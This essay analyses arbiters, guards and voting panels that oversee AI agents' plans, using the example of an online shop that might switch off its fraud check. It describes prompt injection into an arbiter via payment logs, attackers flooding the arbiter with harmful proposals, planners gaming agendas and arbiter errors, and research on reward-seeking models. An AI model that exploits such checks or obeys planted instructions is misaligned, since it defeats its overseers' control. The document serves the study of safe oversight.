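Selection by people takes time. A commenter on Drexler's post asks whether an open agency could act quickly enough to stop a hostile AI, or cheaply enough to compete in most markets. Another reader suggests leaving the evaluation to models, and guesses that running enough of them to check each other would take 10 to 20 times as much computing hardware. The reader thinks users who are liable for any harm would pay for it. Leaving the evaluation to models would solve the speed problem, but a model would then be the arbiter, and people would lose the point of control that made the design attractive.

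Drexler proposes that people choose plans and leave the individual steps to agents. Choosing less often saves people time, but makes it easier to miss something like step fourteen of the rewrite. He accepts that others may build dangerous agents, and that making those agents' goals impossible to achieve may require human coordination that is hard to get.

The amount people can read also limits their control. According to a comment on the post, choosing one of *N* equally likely proposals conveys log₂ *N* bits of information, so even a choice among four billion conveys only about 32 bits, or four bytes. A plan for an advanced task may run to thousands of bytes. The comment recommends showing people two proposals at a time and using their preferences to improve the next pair. Each comparison provides up to one bit, so someone who reads 100 proposals would give at most 50 bits, compared with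 about 6.6 bits from picking one winner among all 100.

This is a good reason to let the arbiter send plans back with comments, and Drexler's model allows for revision. But bits measure how finely people can shape a plan, not how much a decision matters. Rejecting a plan to switch off the fraud check takes one bit and could save the shop. A person with little time to read can still exercise useful control by rejecting dangerous plans, but will have much less say in shaping the good ones.

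### The precedent from company boards

Fama and Jensen's account of why firms separate decision management from decision control helps explain the pattern Drexler sees in human organisations. Shareholders bear the losses if a manager spends their money for personal benefit, but they are often too numerous and too poorly informed to check each decision. Having someone other than the manager ratify and monitor decisions protects shareholders without requiring them to become experts.

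In a large company, the board of directors is at the top of this system. It ratifies and monitors the most important decisions, and it can hire and dismiss senior managers and set their pay. Some managers sit on the board because they know the business. According to Fama and Jensen, outside directors act as arbiters when the managers disagree, and deal with matters such as executive pay, where managers' interests conflict most with shareholders'. The separation applies to each decision, so a person can propose one project and ratify another, as long as nobody has exclusive control over both stages of the same project.

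This precedent gives separation a firmer basis than Drexler's first premise does. Drexler hopes that planners will have no stake in their plans, but Fama and Jensen assume that managers have interests of their own and recommend separate control for that reason. If Soares is right about capable planners, Fama and Jensen's argument for a separate arbiter becomes stronger.

The comparison with corporate boards doesn't transfer completely to AI agents. Fama and Jensen say that outside directors have an incentive to do the job well because they want a reputation as good judges of decisions, and that takeovers are a check on boards that fail. A human arbiter for an AI agent may have a reputation to protect, but a language model in that role has no career, and its developer may never hear about a bad decision. Fama and Jensen were also explaining why the board arrangement survives in competition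 with others, and they did not measure how often boards stop bad projects.

### Davidad's open agency architecture

David "davidad" Dalrymple, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), adds mathematical proof to the checks on a plan. He took the name and many of the broad ideas from Drexler, according to Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), an explanation that he proofread. His design separates learning about the world, planning and acting:

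1. AI systems build a formal model of the relevant parts of the world, and people check it. Other systems help people state, in the same formal language, which outcomes they want to avoid.
2. A planner learns policies, which are rules for acting, inside this model. Software then tries to prove that a policy is very unlikely to cause any of the listed harms.
3. A bargaining program calculates how good each policy would be for each group of people affected, and picks a compromise that no alternative could improve for one group without making another worse off.
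4. Representatives of these groups receive a report on that policy and another on what is likely to happen without it. They then decide, perhaps by weighted vote, whether to deploy it.
5. The deployed policy delegates narrow tasks to agents that run for a short time.

Several components share the arbiter's role. The proof software can remove options, the bargaining program picks one, and the representatives can refuse it. The report on what happens without the policy is useful because it shows the representatives the fallback before they vote. People take part in all but the fastest loops, where an agent has to react in real time.

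Time limits provide another check. Kolly and Segerie suggest that the top-level policy might run for a week and a narrow agent for a minute. An agent's reward would turn negative if it kept going past its limit, so it would learn to stop. They call this a shutdown timer because it doesn't let anyone stop the agent early.

Davidad's design depends less on the planner's motives than Drexler's does, because a proof is valid whoever wrote the plan and for whatever reason. Davidad accepts that the planner might be as capable as a general AI, and relies on the formal specification to keep it working toward the right objective. One reader warned of "playing shell games", in which each part looks harmless because the source of the plan's large effects always seems to be somewhere else. Davidad at least says where those effects come from. The planner does the powerful engineering work, and the proof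 has to constrain it.

The proof is only as reliable as the model of the world and the list of harms. The list may not need to be complete. Kolly and Segerie give the example of protecting hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, which requires no understanding of music. But they doubt that a partial list would be safe for decades. They are also concerned that the major AI companies might have to stop building larger models for at least a year, that the design has many parts that must all work, and that somebody has to decide which groups get a vote and how much each vote counts.

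The proposal grew into Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's funding at £59 million. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would no longer invest in specialised AI systems to use its tools, because frontier AI had advanced so quickly. It would expand the tools instead, and ARIA has since chosen to apply them to cybersecurity.

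Davidad has left ARIA, and Nora Ammann now leads the programme. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he said he still considered the method technically feasible. He no longer expects the international agreement it relied on, under which everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would use this method or an equivalent.

He also described a way to get useful work from an untrusted AI. People give a contained system a problem with perhaps fifty ranked tie-breaking criteria, so that only one answer is correct, and the system must prove that it has found that answer. The shop's owner might ask for the fewest failed payments with no increase in fraud, then the lowest cost, then the smallest change to the code. The AI cannot use the answer to serve a hidden purpose, because it has no discretion over what the answer is. In effect, people make the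 selection in advance by writing the criteria. Davidad estimates that only 5% to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify this tightly.

### Scientist AI as a guard

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a different kind of check in 2025. Their Scientist AI would predict and explain without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The estimate would reflect uncertainty when several theories fit the data but imply different answers.

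As a guard, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause a specified harm, and the scaffold would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. Suppose the shop sets the threshold at 1% and the guard estimates a 90% chance that switching off the fraud check will let stolen cards through (both numbers are invented). The scaffold would block the change, no matter how much it was expected to reduce failed payments.

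The guard is therefore a critic with a veto, and the agent still chooses among the actions that the guard allows. This is much faster than asking a person each time, but people no longer judge individual plans. They exercise control by defining harm and setting the threshold. The guard also has to predict the effects of the agent's actions well, which may require it to be at least as capable as the agent. Bengio hopes that such a capable predictor will not need goals, and Drexler has a similar hope for planners. This may be easier to achieve with predictors, because they do not have to keep a project going despite obstacles.

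A limit on the risk of each action can also allow a large total risk to build up. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing harm, every action falls below a 1% limit. The chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. A developer would therefore need to limit the risk of the whole run as well as the risk of each action.

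## The view that one arbiter is a single point of failure

The case against a central arbiter starts with the fact that every decision passes through it, so a fault in the arbiter can ruin every decision. A guard protects the shop because no action can get around it, but for the same reason, a fault in the guard can affect everything the shop's agents do.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "a single point of control" among an orchestrator's key characteristics. The report, written for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that if the orchestrator divides a task inconsistently, picks the wrong specialist or performs worse as the task gets more complicated, this harms the work of every agent below it and the combined result. Those agents usually can't correct the problem because they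 don't see the whole task. In the shop, a worker could install the retry rule perfectly without learning that the fraud check blocks a good share of the failed payments.

This account only partly fits an arbiter. An arbiter that only chooses among proposals can't divide a task badly, and the proposals come from components that have processed the details. But if the arbiter picks the wrong proposal, the workers are no better able to notice the mistake.

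### Four kinds of failure

An arbiter can stop, slow everything down, choose badly or come under someone else's control.

A stopped arbiter is the easiest of these failures to notice. In the project that preceded Bernstein, the agents ran out of tasks when the language model in charge became inactive. A developer can restart the arbiter or keep a spare one ready, but has to decide what happens to proposals in the meantime. If proposals wait, no bad ones get through, but no work starts. If they go ahead unchecked, a crash at the wrong moment can switch off the fraud check.

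A slow arbiter still makes decisions, but everyone has to wait for them, as Cursor found when hundreds of workers sent their changes to one integrator. Delays grow faster than the workload. If an arbiter takes a minute on average to decide, the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and random decision times gives an average of 6 minutes from proposal to decision when 50 proposals arrive per hour, and 20 minutes when 57 do. At 60 per hour, the queue grows without limit. The Decoder reports that Cursor's newer swarm reached 1,000 commits per second, which would leave a single reviewer one millisecond for each.

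An arbiter's bad choices are harder to detect than a crash, because the system keeps running and the workers keep reporting success. Monitoring may pick up a rise in fraud after the arbiter approves a bad plan, but the trace won't show how many payments a rejected plan would have saved.

An attacker can take control of an arbiter, for example by hiding an instruction in the payment logs that the arbiter then follows. An attacker without that access can still exploit the arbiter's ordinary mistakes. Suppose an arbiter wrongly approves one harmful proposal in a hundred. This is a good record if harmful proposals arrive by accident. But if the arbiter judges each proposal independently, an attacker who submits 300 harmful ones has about a 95% chance of getting at least one approved.

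Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. An arbiter that reads only summaries decides faster but may miss step fourteen of the rewrite. Adding a spare arbiter gives an attacker a second target.

### When an arbiter does more harm than good

An arbiter is worth having if it prevents more failures than it causes. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), a mathematical treatment of agent design, gives a formula for the failures it prevents. Suppose a system divides a task into *n* subtasks, each goes wrong with probability *p*, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. If nobody checks the work, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a central component catches a share *d* of the errors, each subtask leaves an uncorrected error with probability *p*(1 − *d*), so the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

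In Banu's formula, the central component may miss errors but never causes a failure of its own. Testing the objection requires one more quantity, the probability *f* that the arbiter itself fails and ruins the result, however well the workers do. The system then fails with probability

*f* + (1 − *f*)[1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ]

The first term covers runs in which the arbiter fails, and the second covers runs in which it works but at least one worker's error gets past it.

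Suppose a system must complete five subtasks, each with a 10% error rate, and an arbiter catches three quarters of the errors. Without the arbiter, the system fails in 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of runs. A perfectly reliable arbiter cuts the error rate per subtask to 2.5% and the system's failure rate to about 12%. If the arbiter fails in 10% of runs, and the system fails whenever the arbiter does, the system's failure rate is about 21%. The arbiter does harm only if it fails in more than 1 − (0.9/0.975)⁵, or about 33%, of runs.

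An arbiter could therefore ruin almost a third of all runs and still leave this system slightly better off. Without an arbiter, the system has five single points of failure, one for each worker. Reid and colleagues give an invented example of a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". A second agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a third reorganises the factory and a fourth books a fleet of trucks. The misread number costs the company millions, even though these agents have no arbiter.

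But the threshold of 0.33 depends heavily on the other numbers. If each worker errs only 1% of the time, the arbiter does harm once *f* exceeds about 0.037. A developer who upgrades the workers but keeps the old arbiter could make the arbiter the least reliable part of the system.

The threshold also falls if an arbiter's failure does more damage than a worker's, which seems likely because a wrong choice of subgoal misdirects all the workers at once. If an arbiter's failure does three times as much damage as any other failure, the arbiter does more harm than good once *f* exceeds about 0.10.

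The calculation makes several assumptions about independence:

- The workers' errors are independent of each other.
- The arbiter is equally likely to catch each error, whatever else has gone wrong.
- The arbiter's own failures are unrelated to the workers' errors.

Suppose instead that the five workers always make the same mistake at the same time, and the arbiter catches it three quarters of the time. Without an arbiter, the system fails in only 10% of runs. The arbiter therefore has fewer failures to prevent, and adding it increases the failure rate once *f* exceeds about 0.077.

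An arbiter that shares the workers' blind spots also catches fewer of their errors. Banu shows that if a worker errs with probability *p*, a reviewer lapses with the same probability and the correlation between the two is ρ, a bad result gets through with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.1, this is 1% when the two are independent, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5 and 10% when it is perfect, the same rate as with no reviewer.

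### Adding more arbiters

The remedy usually proposed is to have several deciders. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how this affects errors in organisations. They start from the fact that people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. They compare a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level, with what they call a polyarchy, in which approval from any one decider is enough.

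Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend the comparison to committees in which at least *k* of *n* members must approve. If each member independently approves a project with probability *p*, the committee approves it with probability

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*. Suppose that an arbiter for the shop accepts 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. The table shows what happens when the developer adds others that are equally accurate. Its last two columns assume equal numbers of good and bad proposals. They give the net benefit for each pair of one good and one bad proposal, counting the benefit of a good proposal as 1 and leaving out the cost of evaluation.

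| Who must approve | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Net benefit if a bad proposal costs 1 | Net benefit if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arbiter | 90% | 20% | 0.70 | −1.10 |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% | 0.63 | −2.61 |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 10.4% | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.8% | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Requiring two approvals blocks most of the bad proposals that a single arbiter would accept, but it also rejects some good ones. Accepting either arbiter's approval has the opposite effect. A majority of three accepts more good proposals and fewer bad ones than a single arbiter, and it is the best rule in the table when a bad proposal does as much harm as a good one does good. If a bad proposal does ten times as much harm, as switching off the fraud check might, only the rules that require everyone to agree produce a net gain.

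Sah and Stiglitz prove a general version of this. Majority rule is best when members are as likely to accept a bad project as to reject a good one and a project picked at random would break even on average. A stricter rule is best when members are more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one and random projects lose money on average. The shop's arbiters are twice as likely to accept a bad proposal as to reject a good one, so an owner who worries about fraud has reason to require more than a majority.

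However, a strict rule is more vulnerable to an arbiter that stops working. Suppose each arbiter is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others. A rule that needs both of two arbiters can't approve anything about 2% of the time, while a rule that needs any two of three is blocked only about 0.03% of the time. A developer who wants protection against both bad approvals and crashes therefore needs spare arbiters as well as a strict rule.

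These gains disappear if the arbiters always make the same mistakes. Their votes are then unanimous, so every rule in the table accepts 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, just as one arbiter does.

### Condorcet's jury theorem and shared errors

The mathematical case for large panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is more than half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty.

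Each vote is like a toss of a coin that lands on the correct answer more than half the time. A few tosses may mislead, but over many tosses the share of correct answers settles close to the coin's true rate, so the majority is very likely to be correct. If each voter is independently right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of eleven 98.8%.

A large group of voters would then almost always be right, even if each voter were only slightly better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would reach the correct majority decision with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They point out that real electorates are far less reliable, and they attribute the difference to the assumption that voters judge independently.

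Their example is a government that asks economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. Safeguards prevent the advisers from communicating, so they can't influence one another. But they all read the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and they may all interpret the figures using the same theory. If the figures mislead one adviser, they will probably mislead the rest, so consulting more advisers won't help much.

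The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a version of the theorem that allows for this problem. It treats votes as independent only after fixing everything that influences several voters, such as shared evidence. Sometimes, when that evidence is misleading, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Larger groups still do better on average, but their accuracy levels off below certainty.

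Suppose that 90% of the proposals in the shop are straightforward, and each arbiter judges them correctly 80% of the time. The other 10% are misleading, and each arbiter judges them correctly only 20% of the time. One arbiter is right in 74% of all cases, and a majority vote of three is right in about 82%. A panel of any size made up of such arbiters cannot exceed 90%. Larger panels do worse on the misleading proposals. A single arbiter gets 20% of them right, a majority vote of three gets 10.4%, and a majority vote of eleven gets about 1.2%.

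A weakness shared by the panel's members matters most when someone is trying to deceive them. An attacker looks for misleading proposals rather than sending a random mix, and a large panel with a shared weakness rejects fewer of these than one arbiter would. Extra members protect far better against accidental errors than against an attacker who knows the weakness they share.

Agents built on the same or similar language models can fail on the same inputs, which Reid and colleagues call "monoculture collapse". They imagine five fraud-detection agents, all adapted from one model, that check transactions in different ways. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the original model misclassifies, and all five agents miss it. The system then reports high confidence because the agents agree. Using models from different companies may not prevent this, since they often have overlapping training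 data and similar designs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine model judges from seven families were worth only about two independent votes.

Reid and colleagues distinguish between weaknesses that the members start with and conformity, where agents adopt each other's errors because they can see each other's answers. A developer can reduce conformity by hiding the votes until all the members have decided, but this doesn't remove the weaknesses they started with.

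Greater differences between the members would help. Banu suggests checks that rely on tools or formal logic, which don't necessarily fail in the same ways as a language model. In the shop, the second approval could come from a program that runs each proposal against a copy of last month's transactions, including the known frauds. A well-written plan couldn't persuade the program. But the program couldn't assess anything that past transactions don't show, such as whether the new payment code will be easy to maintain.

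### What a panel costs

A panel of three evaluates every proposal three times. Arbiters working in sequence, as in the hierarchy that Sah and Stiglitz describe, make fewer evaluations because the second sees only what the first has approved. If good and bad proposals are equally common, the shop's first arbiter approves 55% of them, so requiring two approvals takes an average of 1.55 evaluations per proposal instead of 2. But accepted proposals take longer, since they wait for two decisions in a row.

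Discussion adds further delay. Sah and Stiglitz note that if each member needs a certain amount of time to explain its view, a committee of nine needs nine times that long when each member addresses the whole group, and 72 times that long when members talk only in pairs. A panel that only votes avoids this delay, but a member that has noticed step fourteen cannot tell the others about it.

Panels also blur responsibility. If the shop's only arbiter approves the removal of the fraud check, the owner knows which component to fix or replace. If two of three approve it, neither approval would have been enough alone, and the developer who chose majority rule also contributed. A record of each vote shows which arbiters approved the removal, but not whether the remedy is a better arbiter or a stricter rule. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that guidance issued in May 2026 by cybersecurity agencies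 in five countries lists reduced accountability among the main risks of agentic AI in general.

The votes also need a rule for combining them, and every decision passes through the single component that applies it. A developer can make this component far more reliable than an arbiter, because code that counts three yes-or-no votes has only eight possible inputs, and a programmer can test them all. The code still needs protection, because an attacker who can lower the required number of votes from three to one has to deceive only one voter.

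Counting becomes harder when the panel ranks several proposals instead of voting yes or no on each. Suppose the shop's three arbiters rank the proposals like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter A | Retries | Rewrite | Fraud check off |
| Arbiter B | Rewrite | Fraud check off | Retries |
| Arbiter C | Fraud check off | Retries | Rewrite |

Two of the three arbiters prefer retries to the rewrite, two prefer the rewrite to switching off the fraud check, and two prefer switching off the fraud check to retries. The majority's preferences form a cycle, a problem Condorcet discovered. If the code first compares retries with the rewrite and then compares the winner with the remaining proposal, the shop switches off its fraud check. If it first compares the rewrite with switching off the fraud check, the shop gets retries. The outcome depends on the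 order of the comparisons, even though each arbiter's preferences stay the same.

Voting yes or no on each proposal separately would avoid the circle. But the panel might then approve both the retries and the rewrite when the shop has the resources for only one, and another component would have to choose between them.

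## The view that whoever writes the options decides

An arbiter can choose only from the proposals that reach it. In the example of three arbiters with circular preferences, the order of the comparisons determined whether the shop kept its fraud check, and none of the arbiters had set that order. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that controlling a group's agenda seems to be enough, in a range of circumstances, to control its decision. If the same holds for AI agents, a planner with no power to start work could still control what the shop does.

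### One proposer and a bad fallback

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed the extreme case, in which one party writes the only proposal. Their example was local referendums in the United States, where an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget and voters accept or reject it. The official wants the largest budget that will pass. If voters reject it, the law determines what the district spends.

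In a version with a single voter, suppose a planner in the shop proposes how many weeks to spend rewriting the payment code. The arbiter's ideal is 5 weeks, and it prefers whichever option is closer to 5. The planner is biased towards rewriting code and aims for 9. If the arbiter refuses, the shop does nothing, so the fallback is 0. Nine weeks is 4 away from the arbiter's ideal and 0 is 5 away, so the planner offers 9 and the arbiter accepts. The planner gets all 9 weeks even though the arbiter was free to refuse and made no mistake.

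If the fallback rises to 3, perhaps because the shop always sets aside three weeks for routine code maintenance, the arbiter can get within 2 of its ideal by refusing. The planner can then get at most just under 7. If the fallback were 5, the planner could not get the arbiter to accept anything higher.

Adding a second, competing planner also helps. If it offers 4, the arbiter takes 4 rather than 7 or 9. The first planner could win again by offering just under 6, so the second planner's offer improves the result even if the arbiter rejects it. But this works only if the planners have different aims. With a fallback of 0, two planners that both aim for 9 can both offer 9. Planners with different aims might still collude.

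Romer and Rosenthal prove that a worse fallback never reduces what the official can get and often increases it. Their example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. If a new bridge is worth building at all, its ideal size shouldn't depend on the condition of the old one, but voters with a bad bridge will approve a more expensive replacement. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can pass a budget that every voter would prefer to cut. Voters can be better off when the official may spend a modest amount without asking them, because rejecting a proposal then no longer leaves them without service. The shop's three weeks of maintenance have the same effect.

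The model assumes a single vote and an official who knows exactly what the voters will accept. A planner that misjudges the arbiter's limit may ask for too much and end up with the fallback. Letting the arbiter send proposals back is of limited help, because a planner with three attempts can offer 9 each time, and on the last attempt the arbiter must still choose between 9 and 0. The planner must also be unable to change the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal's official can't rewrite the law that sets it, but a planner that submits its only plan an hour before a deadline makes refusal worse for the arbiter.

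The arbiter in this example judged every option correctly, so better judgement would not have helped. A scaffold developer would do more good by adding a proposer with different leanings and a fallback that the owner could accept temporarily. In the shop, this might mean asking one planner for the best plan that doesn't change the payment code, and referring the decision to the owner if the arbiter rejects every plan.

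### The first offer usually wins

Rival proposals help only if the arbiter compares them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a study led by Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors. One customer, for example, wants crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with some, receives offers and pays for one, so it is the arbiter and the sellers' agents are the proposers.

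The customers' agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the most balanced, but even in its best result it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first typically gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage, which would give sellers more reason to respond quickly than to improve quality or lower prices.

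Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents accept the first offer that is good enough instead of comparing offers. This is harmless when the later offers are no better, but an agent that pays before they arrive can't check whether they are. A scaffold could prevent the problem by holding every proposal until the last one has arrived or a deadline has passed. A separate test suggests that this would help with strong models. Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses in different positions in the search results, and the leading models chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the third-listed business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

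Longer lists made the agents' choices worse. When the number of search results in the restaurant market rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit (the value of what they got minus the price) fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, and that some of these made the early offers that the agents accepted. When the agents received only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Short lists may therefore be good for customers, but they give a great deal of power to whatever picks the three businesses.

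### Position and wording

Models can also favour options in certain positions when they see all the options at once. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, set up a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and varied prices, ratings and labels at random, with 500 versions for each of eight kinds of product. All three models they tested favoured the top row. Within a row, GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Their estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left of eight identical products about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4%. If position had no effect, it would choose each product 12.5% of the time.

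Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Position effects also persisted when a plain ranked list of product data replaced the web page, so the layout was not the cause. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top, so a correction for the old bias would have made the new one worse.

The wording of an option also affects how often it is chosen. Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite one product's description using data on competitors' sales, without changing the product itself. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on which model did the shopping.

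These models date from 2025, but newer ones still have the problem when they judge pairs of texts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models by showing them each pair in both orders and measuring how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 for Qwen 3 8B. Frontier models and models that reason before answering generally had smaller gaps, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 had gaps of at least 5 points.

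The direction of the bias also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons in which the order of two summaries affected a model's verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 of 908 such cases, and whichever came first in only one. The rush to accept first offers in the marketplace therefore doesn't reflect a general preference for whatever comes first.

A model whose verdict changes when the options are reordered may be biased towards a position, or it may rate the options about equally. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models judged 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, the models chose the same position both times, and so reversed their verdict, in 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

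A developer can guard against both problems by having the arbiter compare each pair in both orders and counting the pair as tied if the verdict changes. Three proposals need six comparisons, which take little compute, but ten need 90. The scaffold also needs a tie-breaking rule that no proposer can exploit, such as choosing at random.

### Why the arbiter overrates the winner

Even an arbiter that ignores order and wording will make random errors, and choosing the best-rated proposal tends to select one that the arbiter has overrated. Suppose the true values of proposals follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the arbiter's ratings add an independent error with the same distribution. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean,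 so the best-rated of ten proposals has an average rating of about 2.2. Half the variance in ratings comes from true value, so the winning proposal's true value is on average half its rating, or about 1.1.

| Number of proposals | Average rating of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

The arbiter still benefits from more proposals, because the winner's true value keeps rising. But it can choose wrongly if it treats the ratings as true values. If the fallback is worth 1.5 and the arbiter rates the best of ten proposals at 2.2, it will approve that proposal, although the fallback is better. In this example, the arbiter could correct for the error by halving every rating before comparing it with the fallback.

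Hu and Tang (2026) give the general formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. The arbiter overrates the winner by an average of (1 − *h*²)σκ, where *h*² is the share of the variance in ratings that reflects true value, σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, and κ is the average maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per option. In this example, the arbiter overrates the winner by 0.5 × 1.41 × 1.54, or about 1.1.

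Hu and Tang also measured the effect in systems where a language model proposes changes to its own instructions and fixed code decides whether to keep them. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions. The code tested them on a small set of tasks and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then checked the results on 600 other tasks. The first rewrite often helped because the starting instructions were only one sentence long. After that, only 4% to 39% of the proposals were improvements. When the code chose using 16 tasks, the final version's score overstated its accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 tasks, the overstatement was 1 to 5 points.

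Stricter rules for accepting changes did not reliably produce better instructions. But testing the first and current versions on 64 tasks that had played no part in the selection removed the average bias in the reported improvement, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The shop's owner could similarly have a separate component evaluate the winning plan from scratch before anyone compares it with the fallback.

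Selection for error also works against honest proposers. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers ten bidders competing for an item that is worth the same to all of them. A bidder with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all underestimate its value, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Similarly, if ten planners offered equally good plans and the arbiter picked the one with the highest predicted reduction in failed payments, a planner with perfect forecasts would hardly ever win.

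### Rare but enormous errors

Adding proposals stops helping if the arbiter occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose it hugely overrates one proposal in a hundred, regardless of the proposal's value, and these errors vary so much in size that the largest one decides the winner. The best-rated of ten proposals is then worth 0.98 on average, slightly less than before. The best-rated of 100 is worth only 0.65, compared with 1.8 without these errors. With 1,000 proposals, an error almost certainly decides the winner, which is worth no more on average than a proposal picked at random.

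Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat an option's score as the sum of its true value and an independent error, and consider only options that score above some threshold. If extreme errors are as rare as in a normal distribution and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of these options grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are much more common, and true values are much less heavy-tailed, the average falls back to that of all options, because an extremely high score is then almost always due to an extreme error.

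Kwa and colleagues examined two small reward models, which score text during training, and found no clear sign of heavy tails. But they warn that errors in practice are probably not independent of true value, and that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. An arbiter that reads plans written by other agents seems likely to be one such source, because a hidden instruction to award full marks could produce an error far larger than any ordinary misjudgement.

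Capping the scale at 10 limits such errors but creates ties at the top. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example in which the best of four responses is worth 0.90. A judge that gives all four the top score is choosing at random, and gets about 0.74 on average. The same judge could still have a good overall record if it tells good responses from bad ones on other tasks. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that models judging the work of research agents were less accurate at picking the verified answer when it was mixed in with several flawed ones than when they compared it with a single alternative. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, since a judge that ranks the right answer above each of five others 90% of the time, independently, ranks it above all five only 59% of the time.

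### Proposers trained to win approval

So far the proposers have not adapted to the arbiter. If a developer trains a planner on the arbiter's approvals, the planner can learn to find and exploit the arbiter's errors, including very large ones that it would otherwise find only by chance.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes models aim for approval in this way. If the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves exactly like one that tries to do what the developers want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In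 one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

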